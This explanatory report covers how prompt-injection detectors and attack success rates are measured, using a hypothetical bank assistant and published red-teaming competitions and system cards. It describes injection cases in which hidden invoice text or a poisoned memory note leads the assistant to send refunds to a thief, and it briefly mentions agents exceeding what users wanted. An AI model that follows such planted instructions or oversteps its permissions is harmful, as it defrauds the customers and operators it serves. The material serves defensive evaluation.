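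An ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless input. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking inputs well from making acceptable allow-or-block decisions, and the two can move in opposite directions. When Liu also gave the detector Sheltron the user's request, the area rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. A results table that reported only the area would show an improvement, even though the detector missed more attacks at that false positive rate.

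Using two detectors in sequence can improve the trade-off. A fast one flags many sessions, and a slower one examines only those. Suppose the bank's first stage flags 99% of attacks and 5.5% of harmless sessions. The second stage then receives about 56,000 sessions, of which 990 are attacks. That is 1.8%, compared with 0.1% of all sessions. If the second stage flags 91% of those attacks and 1% of the harmless sessions, the bank gets about 1,450 alerts, and 62% of them are real. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the harmless sessions that reach the second stage are the ones that look most like attacks.

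### How researchers test detectors

Meghnagi and colleagues describe three kinds of detector: fixed rules that look for known attack phrases, classifiers that judge the meaning of a text, and detectors that look for unusual behaviour, such as a strange sequence of tool calls. Most published tests are of classifiers. Researchers run the classifier on a set of labelled attacks and a set of harmless inputs and count the errors, so the result depends heavily on which inputs they choose.

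A large attack set may contain less variety than its size suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, found that one published collection consisted of a single harmful request with many different endings. A detector that recognised that request could have scored close to 100% on the collection and failed on a different request. *Beyond AUROC* therefore built a replacement with 850 different requests.

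The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless inputs are tested. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers on two sets of chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set and 26% of the other, harder set. Ordinary customers would hardly notice such a classifier, but a professional chemist might find it unusable. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) uses harmless inputs chosen because they are likely to cause false alarms, and warns that the resulting rates don't estimate what a company would see in practice.

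Test sets also contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), 47% of the 105,000 samples are malicious. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would have 99% precision on that mix, compared with 8% on the bank's traffic. The F1 score, the most common single summary, is also inflated because it is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. It would be 94% on the test mix and 15% on the bank's traffic.

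F1 can also favour a detector that raises far more false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) used general-purpose models to look for planted instructions in web pages. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 had F1 scores between 87 and 90 but flagged 19% to 28% of harmless pages. Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower, between 84 and 87, but flagged 4% to 5% of harmless pages. For an assistant that reads thousands of ordinary pages a day, Opus 5.5 looks like the better choice.

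*BrowseSafe++* also found that a model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model flagged that instruction as an attack in a separate test. The detection rate therefore can't replace the attack success rate, which must be measured separately.

### Leakage between training and test data

A detector can do well on a test because its training data contained the same or very similar material. Researchers call this leakage. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) measured its effect by testing one classifier in two ways. When the test prompts were a random tenth of the data, accuracy was 100%. The prompts came from shared templates, so the classifier had already seen near-copies. When the researchers kept three types of attack out of the training data and tested mostly on those, accuracy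 fell to 75.5%.

Another safeguard is to leave a whole dataset out of training and test on it, as *When Benchmarks Lie* does with its collection. Of the 17 datasets it tests this way, 11 are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier trained on them can get them right by recognising each dataset's style, without learning anything about attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that leaves out whole datasets, removes duplicates across datasets, and fixes the threshold at a low false positive rate.

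Liu checked for leakage in 15 detectors that companies can download today, comparing them on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents that use tools, while BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. For the agent benchmarks, he replayed the correct tool calls without a language model, once in a clean environment and once with attacks inserted. Any output that differed between the two runs contained an injection, which gave him reliable labels. The table shows three of the detectors, with thresholds set so that each flags 1% of a benchmark's harmless inputs.

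| Detector | Detection rate, AgentDojo | Detection rate, τ-bench | Detection rate, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, the benchmark on which it looks like the best choice and for which a 2025 comparison of open detectors praised it. None of the attacks in Liu's main test was among those inputs, so a search for copied attacks would have found no problem, but the inputs came from the same generator and had the same form as the test. Horizon-Labs was the best of the 15 detectors on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no data it shared with them, but its developers had trained it on similar-looking tool outputs.

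False alarms were more predictable, since a detector that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too. But false-alarm rates on ordinary prose poorly predicted those on the two benchmarks. One detector from the company ProtectAI flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. The bank should therefore test any detector on its own invoices and refund confirmations before buying it.

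These false positive rates are imprecise. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, but by the 3 ÷ n rule for a count of zero, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. On τ-bench it flagged 0.7%. The bank needs a rate below 0.1% for even half its alerts to be real, and showing that would take about 3,000 harmless outputs without one false alarm. Detection rates fall when attackers adapt to a particular detector, so Liu treats his as upper limits.

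### Scoring messages or sessions

A detector's false positive rate can be much lower per message than per session. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and a session has 20 messages, about 2% of harmless sessions will contain a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. At the bank, that is about 19,800 sessions a month. Only 4% of flagged sessions would then contain a real attack, compared with 47% when the 0.1% rate applied to whole sessions.

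Errors tend to cluster because one session may contain many similar messages that are hard to classify. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean outputs in AgentDojo. With three or four outputs per task, independent errors would have affected about 70% of tasks, but the actual figure was 59.8%. Liu assumes that a single flagged output makes the user's task fail, so the agent would still fail most of its tasks.

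The detection rate also depends on the unit. An attack spread over ten messages counts as one success if a team scores sessions and the detector flags any of them. If the team scores messages, the same attack may count as one success and nine failures. Session scoring seems closer to what the bank cares about, although it gives full credit for an alert that comes after the money has left. (How quickly an alert leads to action is a separate measurement.)

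### Results from a developer's own classifiers

Developers can test detectors on traffic that outsiders never see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may act without asking the user. The classifier's results show the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
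|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column is the most reliable because it comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The second comes from only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval around the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. In those cases the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, with no attacker involved. They are useful evidence about dangerous actions in general, but the 17% doesn't measure the share of prompt injections that get through.

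At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 100 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block. To limit the disruption, Anthropic lets the agent try another approach after a block and calls in a person only after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report on a different Anthropic system, which blocks attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the share of harmless queries it would refuse can't be much higher than 0.05% and may be lower.

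The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. An earlier paper reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first version of the system, so refusals seem to have fallen by almost nine tenths. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the previous generation, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final design's main advantages over those two were that it cost far less to run and that hired testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempt.

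### Attacks that the detector missed

All these tests use labelled inputs, but in live traffic nobody has labelled the sessions that the detector let pass. After reviewing the alerts, the bank's analysts know that 900 were real and 9,990 were false, but not how many of the other 989,110 sessions contained an attack.

The bank can therefore calculate precision exactly, if its analysts judge the alerts correctly, and the false positive rate almost exactly, because nearly all its traffic is harmless. But it can't calculate the detection rate without knowing how many attacks the detector missed. The rate is 90% if the detector missed 100 attacks and 10% if it missed 8,100, and the bank's dashboard would show the same numbers in both cases.

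Some dashboards may show a "detection rate" anyway. Suppose customers' complaints reveal 10 of the 100 missed attacks, and the bank divides the attacks its detector flagged by all the attacks it knows about. The result, 900 ÷ 910 or 99%, is too high because it leaves out the 90 attacks that nobody found. It would fall if complaints revealed more of them.

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the unflagged sessions. Reviewers need the full log of each session, not only the chat. This is difficult because only about one unflagged session in 9,900 contains an attack. The table assumes that reviewing a session takes two minutes.

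| Sessions audited | Hours of work | Missed attacks the audit would find on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 333 | 1 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 3,333 | 10 | Almost zero |

An audit of 1,000 sessions that finds no missed attacks supports only the claim that the detection rate is at least 23%. If an audit of 10,000 sessions finds none, the lower limit rises to 75%. Small audits are still worth doing because they could expose a detector that misses most attacks, but they can't distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 95%.

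### Making audits cheaper

Reviewers can find more attacks by concentrating on suspicious sessions, but they then need to correct their estimates for the uneven sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that a purely random sample gives an unbiased estimate but a very noisy one when errors are rare. The alternative is to select risky items more often and give each one less weight in the estimate.

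*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has run daily for over a year. The system samples from everything users saw, whether or not anyone had reported it. Content with a high risk score or many views is more likely to be sampled, so the calculation divides by that likelihood to keep the final estimate representative of all views.

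At the bank, suppose 80 of the 100 missed attacks are among the 10,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores. The bank audits 2,000 of those sessions and 8,000 of the rest. It should find about 16 attacks in the first group, each representing 5, which gives a good estimate of the true 80. It will probably find none in the second group, and if it finds one, that attack will represent 122. The bank therefore learns a lot about attacks that the detector nearly flagged but very little about those that received low scores, which may be the new and dangerous ones.

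Even a well-designed sample may contain too few violations to estimate a detection rate precisely. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) sampled both flagged and unflagged transcripts to measure how many violations an automatic scanner caught. Reaching the target of 100 confirmed violations was difficult, and the estimates of the detection rate had wide confidence intervals.

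Using a language model as the reviewer costs over 90% less than human review, according to Dobi and colleagues, which makes much larger samples affordable. OpenAI has used roughly 200,000 or more live conversations per model to estimate how often its models behave in unwanted ways, though it was not studying attacks. A sample of 200,000 of the bank's unflagged sessions would contain about 20 missed attacks.

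But the automatic reviewer has a false positive rate too, and the base-rate problem returns in a worse form. If it catches 90% of the missed attacks and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless sessions, the bank would estimate about 1,080 missed attacks instead of 100. Its detection rate would appear to be 45% when it was really 90%. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for this:

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

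Here r is the reviewer's detection rate and f is its false positive rate. The correction works well if f is small compared with the measured share. At the bank it isn't, and estimating f at 0.11% when it was really 0.10% would make the corrected number of missed attacks negative. Having a person check every session the model marks is safer. In a sample of 10,000, that would be only about 11 sessions, of which perhaps one is a real attack.

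People miss attacks as well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a study the company commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task where one permission request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Auditors looking for attacks should do much better than testers busy with something else. Still, if the bank's auditors caught only half of the attacks in their sample, the true number of missed attacks would be twice their estimate.

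Planted attacks avoid much of this work, but they include only tricks the testers already know. Complaints cost nothing to collect, but customers rarely complain about an attack that failed, so complaints are a poor measure of how many attempts the detector missed. A random audit can find kinds of attack that nobody expected. It would also be sensible to hide a few planted attacks in the audit sample to measure how many the auditors miss.

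## Attack success rates in security testing

Testers can also use planted attacks to measure how often the assistant does what an attacker wants, whether or not a detector flags the attack. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their goal, for a stated attacker and number of attempts. If the bank's testers send 200 invoices with hidden instructions and the assistant pays 12 of them, the rate is 6%.

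The rate works as a leading indicator because testers can measure it before any customer loses money. They can repeat the test whenever the bank changes its model, its filters or the assistant's tools. If the rate jumps from 6% to 30% just before a release, the bank can hold the release. The bank's monthly compromise rate would show the same problem only after thieves had exploited it.

But the testers' 6% isn't a forecast of how many real attacks will succeed. Testers send strong attacks, while many real attackers probably copy old ones, and only 1% of the attempts in the bank's live traffic succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the same point about OpenAI's rates, which cover attempts in the company's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. Using 6% in the bank's formula for expected losses would make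 the result six times too high.

With only 200 invoices in each test, a fall from 6% to 3% after the next release could also easily be chance.

### What to state with the rate

An attack success rate means little unless the tester also reports the attacker's goal, knowledge, and number of attempts, which safeguards were on, and who judged success.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that attack success rates differed widely depending on the attacker's goal. In each scenario of *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the agent was doing an ordinary task for its user when it came across material containing an attacker's instructions. The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate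 was 57%, but attacks that made the agent run a malicious program succeeded often, while mass theft of files succeeded much less often. An organisation that tracks only the average could miss a rise in the success rate of the most damaging attacks if harmless ones became harder at the same time.

Success rates also depend on the route of attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in a public competition, the average success rate was 5.7% for attackers who typed to the agent directly and 27.1% for those who planted instructions in outside material. A company that tests both routes could therefore lower its overall rate just by running more direct tests.

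Tests also differ in how much the attacker knows. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker must use an injection to extract private information from a conversation it has never seen. In the coding tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the attacker practises on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, since a real attacker rarely knows the target so well.

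In that coding test, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts without Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect tool output before the model acts on it, and in 2.05% with them. Safeguards can also change which model a test measures. When a classifier blocks a risky request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and in this test it answered 95% of the requests. For the earlier Fable 5 the share was 99%, although Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that such safeguards trigger in less than 5% of ordinary sessions. The published rate for Fable 5 was therefore almost entirely a rate for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan, the security company that ran these tests, also found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default had changed.

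The definition of a successful attack can differ within a single study. In the human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack counted as successful only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The automated attacks only had to complete the attacker's task, so the human and automated rates aren't directly comparable.

People may disagree about whether a jailbreak gave the attacker anything of value. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and rejected them. According to the company, some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Success is easier to judge when an attacker seeks refunds from a bank, because the bank's refund ledger shows whether the money left.

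### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 99% in 500. A low success rate per attempt can therefore still leave a bank at high risk if attackers can email it repeatedly for free.

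Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose 1 in 100 of the bank's document types always fools the assistant and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who keeps trying one randomly chosen type has only a 1% chance of success after 100 attempts. For a given average rate, such differences between targets always make the formula's answer too high.

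Published tests clearly show the effect. The table compares the formula with results from CAISI, Anthropic, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and a VentureBeat article on Opus 4.6.

| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
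| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 9% | 6.5% |

The gap is widest when there are many attempts, because by then most of the easy targets have been breached and the hard ones remain. In the Fable 5.1 coding test, 9 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. If every attempt had had the same independent 9.26% chance of success, the probability of a given scenario withstanding all 200 would have been less than one in 100 million.

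Learning by the attacker has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success per attempt and, after 20 failures, learns enough to raise it to 5%. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 99% instead of 63%. The defender can learn too, by blocking an account after its tenth strange message, which reduces the number of attempts an attacker gets. So the bank should measure success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and use the formula only as a rough check. It should also have a basis for choosing 100, such as the number of messages one sender can get through before the bank blocks him.

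An "attempt" may be one message or a whole conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study by the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested the same commercial models both ways and got two different rankings.

### New attacks and public competitions

CAISI's other main result was that attacks developed specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded far more often than those already in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated office and kept others back for the test. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank, for which the testers hadn't designed them.

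Both tests used the same model. The 11% figure depended as much on the age of the attacks as on the model's security, so it was a very misleading measure of security by itself.

Public competitions avoid this problem by paying many people to look for new attacks. The competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had almost 2,000 participants, who made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts. The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which must use a different denominator or weighting. When the researchers later ran a selected set of the attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten queries.

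A later competition, run by Gray Swan, covered agents that use tools, write code or control a computer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, with 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. Participants succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (about 200 attempts per success) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 12 attempts per success).

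Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in this competition and 4.7% of the time at one attempt in the test that The Decoder describes. The rates probably differ because the competition counts every participant's failed experiments, while the other test used attacks that were already very strong. The 0.5% rate is closer to what a defender would see in logs during a determined campaign, and the 4.7% rate is closer to the danger from an attacker who already has a good attack.

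CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which uses the same data, reports that more capable models weren't consistently harder to attack, so a bank can't assume that an upgrade makes its assistant safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was much less common. A test built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look more secure than it is.

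### Rates in developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The table gives the main prompt-injection rates from the September 2026 cards for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has since published a card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The shared benchmark is a collection of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Where a cell has two entries, the second was measured with extra safeguards against injection.

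| Model and test | Attacker | Extra safeguards | Success rate | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, shared benchmark | 1,804 fixed attacks | Off | 1.0% | 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, shared benchmark | 1,810 fixed attacks | On, type not stated | 8.5% | 15 attempts |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, shared benchmark | 1,804 fixed attacks | Unclear | 9.2% | 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, internal test | Automated attacker | Not stated | 0.21% | One query |
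| Fable 5.1, coding | Trained on the 40 test scenarios | Off / on | 9.26% / 2.05% | One attempt |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | Trained for longer, for the same scenarios | Off / on | 56.87% / 12.80% | One attempt |
| Fable 5.1, controlling a screen | Optimised on the 14 test scenarios | Off / on | 0.07% / 0.07% | One attempt |
| Fable 5.1, browsing | Attacks developed on Opus 4.7 | Off / on | 2.64% / 0% | One attempt |

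Only the first three rows allow a fair comparison between companies, though the attacks and safeguards differ slightly. On that benchmark, Fable 5.1 did much better than GPT-6 Astra. The 0.21% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's 9.26% for coding are not comparable, so they do not show that Astra is 44 times as safe. VentureBeat warned against comparing an earlier pair of figures, GPT-5.5's robustness score of 0.963 and a 31.5% success rate against an Anthropic model in a browser. OpenAI tested known attacks, whereas Anthropic's attacker adapted to the model's responses.

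Google's own figures are harder to compare with these. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 lists prompt injection under mitigations but gives no attack success rate. Google DeepMind (2025) says that training Gemini on automatically generated attacks lowered their success rate. Anthropic, a competitor, reported the 9.2% figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash, although Gray Swan ran the test.

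No browsing attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the 3 ÷ n rule would give an upper bound of 0.27% on the success rate per attempt. But attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so counting scenarios is safer and gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the share of scenarios that an attacker could break in ten attempts.

The most dangerous uses also vary by model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment but often did when the model controlled a screen. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable to attack when coding. The bank can't infer from either result whether an assistant that reads invoices is safe, so it has to test its own.

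### Measures of attacker effort

Attack success rates near 0% or 100% no longer distinguish between systems. Every expert may eventually bypass two chatbots' safeguards, but take ten minutes with one and a week with the other. Time-to-bypass, one of the examples in NIST's Playbook, measures this difference. A useful record of it includes the tester's skill and tools, what counted as a bypass, and when timing began.

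A report of how long testers took to succeed should also include the testers who failed. Suppose a bank hires five experts to try to obtain a refund by prompt injection. Three succeed, after 3, 5 and 9 hours, and the other two each give up after 40. The average for those who succeeded is less than 6 hours, and the median for all five is 9 hours. Dividing the total of 97 hours by the three successes gives 32 expert hours per finding. All three figures are correct, but a bank that reported the average this year and the hours per finding next year would seem to have become almost six times as secure, even if the test results were the same.

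Expert hours can be converted into money. At £100 an hour, finding a working attack costs about £3,200. A thief who gets £240 per refund would need 14 refunds to recover that, so if the bank usually notices after four, the thief would usually lose money. This reasoning fails once someone shares the attack, because other thieves can then use it without paying to find it. The cost of finding an attack also falls as automated tools improve, even if the safeguards don't change.

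A bounty is a less direct measure of the work an attack requires, because the organiser chooses the price. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a competition that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge and $14,600 more to the seven top scorers. Those sums were enough to attract competitors, but they don't measure how much work the attacks required. If nobody claims a £1,000 bounty, the safeguard may be strong, or good testers may have had better-paid work. The bank would learn more by raising the bounty until someone claims it.

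The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many forbidden requests, for questions about biological misuse. The time rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. This increase of about forty times is based on only those two models, and the institute still found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested.

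Later results suggest the same trend but can't be added to the series. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists multi-turn jailbreaks better than its predecessors, but measures the attacker's budget in attempts instead of hours. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Neither result shows how many hours an expert would need today, and a jailbreak trend can't establish how well an agent resists instructions hidden in an email.

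### Real progress or an old test

On the shared benchmark, the attack success rate over 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5, released in June 2026, to 1.0% for Fable 5.1 in September. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These are fairly good signs of progress, because an outside company ran the tests and Gray Swan plans to refresh the benchmark every quarter. OpenAI also tested resistance to jailbreaks with attackers kept out of training, and Astra did better than earlier models.

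Anthropic's stronger coding attacker succeeded in 86.87% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. All its successes against Fable 5.1 came through the older fallback model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This may overstate Fable 5.1's own resistance to attack, because a classifier decides which requests go to the older model, and those it leaves for Fable 5.1 may be less dangerous.

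With the scenarios and models unchanged, a stronger attacker raised the attack success rate from 9.26% to 56.87% for Fable 5.1, and from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5 with thinking switched on. Opus 5 had a much lower rate than Fable 5.1 against the old attacker but a higher rate against the new one, so a buyer who relied on the old test would have chosen the model that the new attacker broke more often.

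Training can make a test outdated before anyone notices. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models so that they can train defences, but withholds some to protect the benchmark. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and uses GPT-Red's attacks in its internal tests. On those tests, the success rate of indirect injections fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate per attempt, estimated with the independence formula, fell only about 3.5-fold. This gap is what one would expect if Astra had learned to resist GPT-Red in particular, though some of it may come from the conversion or the choice of scenarios. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models do almost perfectly on them, which is sensible but ends the longest series that outsiders could have followed.

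Models have probably become much better at resisting familiar attacks and somewhat better at resisting new ones. A falling rate on a fixed set of attacks can't separate the two. Testing both the old and the new model with both old and fresh attacks can, as in this invented example:

| | Old attacks | Fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 20% | 45% |
| This year's model, if progress is real | 2% | 10% |
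| This year's model, if the test is stale | 2% | 44% |

Attack success rates for two models are comparable only if testers put the same effort into attacking each, say 40 expert hours with the same tools. If they develop all the new attacks on last year's model, this year's will look too good. Testers should develop attacks on some scenarios and measure success on others, as CAISI did, and withhold the attacks from the developer until the test is over. The safeguards and the rule for success must be the same for both models, and results from a fallback to a third model need a separate row.

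New attacks are expensive, so the bank might commission them twice a year and run its fixed set of invoices at every release. A fall in the success rate on the fixed set may mean only that the assistant has learned those invoices, but a rise means that known attacks have started working again, which is reason enough to stop a release.

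## Time to detect, contain and recover

Some attacks will succeed even against a release that has passed every test. The bank's losses then depend partly on how soon staff notice the compromise and how soon they stop it.

Suppose the bank gives its assistant a memory, a shared file of notes that it reads at the start of every session. Hidden text in an invoice makes the assistant save a false note that refunds on one shop's orders go to a new account, which belongs to a thief. About two customers a day ask for such a refund, for £240 on average.

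| Event | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| First malicious input | The assistant reads the invoice and saves the false note | 2 March, 08:00 |
| First harmful action | The assistant sends a refund to the thief | 4 March, 08:00 |
| Alert | A monitor flags repeated payments to the new account | 10 March, 02:00 |
| Acknowledgement | An analyst opens the alert and recognises the fraud | 10 March, 08:00 |
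| Containment | The security team withdraws the assistant's access to the refund tool | 10 March, 09:00 |
| Fix | Engineers delete the note and stop invoices from changing the memory | 12 March, 08:00 |
| Verified recovery | The assistant passes its tests and starts issuing refunds again | 17 March, 08:00 |

The time to detect runs from the start of the compromise to its discovery. In this case, it was the 6 days from the first refund until the analyst recognised the fraud. If she had closed the alert as a false alarm, the time to detect would have kept increasing. The time to contain runs from discovery until the attacker can do no further harm, which took 1 hour. The time to recover runs from discovery until the bank has restored the system to a trusted state, which took 7 days, including the hour of containment. It is also useful to measure the time to acknowledge, which was 6 hours from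 the alert until someone opened it, and the time from discovery until engineers fixed the cause, which was 2 days.

The thief could collect money for 6 days and 1 hour, enough for about 12 refunds, or £2,880. Cutting containment time from an hour to a minute would have prevented at most one refund. Finding the fraud two days after the first refund would have saved about two thirds of the money.

The bank could instead count from the invoice's arrival, which gives a time to detect of 8 days. This count includes the two days in which staff could have found the false note before it caused any loss. But an analyst can trace a refund on 4 March to an invoice from 2 March only if the logs connect the two sessions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide for security teams, recommends logging an identifier that does this. Without one, the bank may date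 the compromise from the first refund it finds, which would make its detection time look shorter.

### One name for several intervals

Contrast Security's *Metrics That Actually Matter*, part of the manual for the company's attack-detection software, defines "mean time to detect" differently, as the average time between an alert and the moment an analyst opens it. By this definition, the bank detected the fraud in 6 hours instead of 6 days. If an attack went unnoticed for 30 days before setting off an alert, and an analyst opened the alert 10 minutes later, its time to detect would be 10 minutes, which meets the manual's highest standard of under 15 minutes. Attacks that never set off an alert aren't counted in the average.

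The formula also includes every alert, even false ones. If 92 of 100 alerts are false, as with the bank's first detector, the average mostly measures how fast analysts open false alarms.

Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software, calls the same interval the mean time to acknowledge. It warns that engineers with a target for this number will acknowledge alerts quickly without necessarily dealing with them.

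The abbreviation MTTR is even less clear. According to Rootly, the R can stand for resolve, recover or repair. Contrast Security uses it for "remediate" and measures from the discovery of a vulnerability to a verified fix, so the measured time can begin without any attack. For the fraud at the bank, an MTTR of 2 days (until the fix) and one of 7 days (until recovery) could both be correct. Contrast Security advises its customers to ignore industry benchmarks and compare themselves with their own previous quarter, which at least keeps the definition constant.

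### Containing an attack and recovering from it

In an ordinary intrusion, responders isolate a computer or disable an account. Shutting down an AI assistant may likewise be the safest response, but Meghnagi and colleagues point out that this is costly if customers depend on it. They recommend a plan of graduated responses for each system, including a way to revoke an agent's access to a single connector within minutes, without redeploying the application. After the bank revokes its assistant's access to the refund tool, the assistant can still handle the 80% of sessions in which it only answers questions.

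In a summary of its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) says the report treats "revocation latency", the time to cut off a compromised agent, as an outcome to measure. Microsoft also advises companies to give each agent its own identity instead of one borrowed from an employee. This makes containment easier, because staff can cut off the agent without locking out a colleague.

The Coalition for Secure AI lists containment and repair steps that vary with the system's design, such as resetting an assistant's memory, quarantining a source of documents or disabling an agent's tools. Each step stops some kinds of harm but may leave others possible.

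| Action | What it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a tool | Harm through that tool | The planted instruction, and harm through other tools |
| Tighten a filter | Inputs similar to the one that worked | New wordings, and instructions already in the memory |
| Clear the memory or cut off a document source | Instructions in that memory or source | Copies elsewhere, and the weakness that let the instructions in |
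| Roll back the model | Faults that came with the newer version | Faults in the older version, and anything stored outside the model |
| Retrain on trusted data | Behaviour that the model learned from poisoned data | The effects of poisoned data that nobody found |

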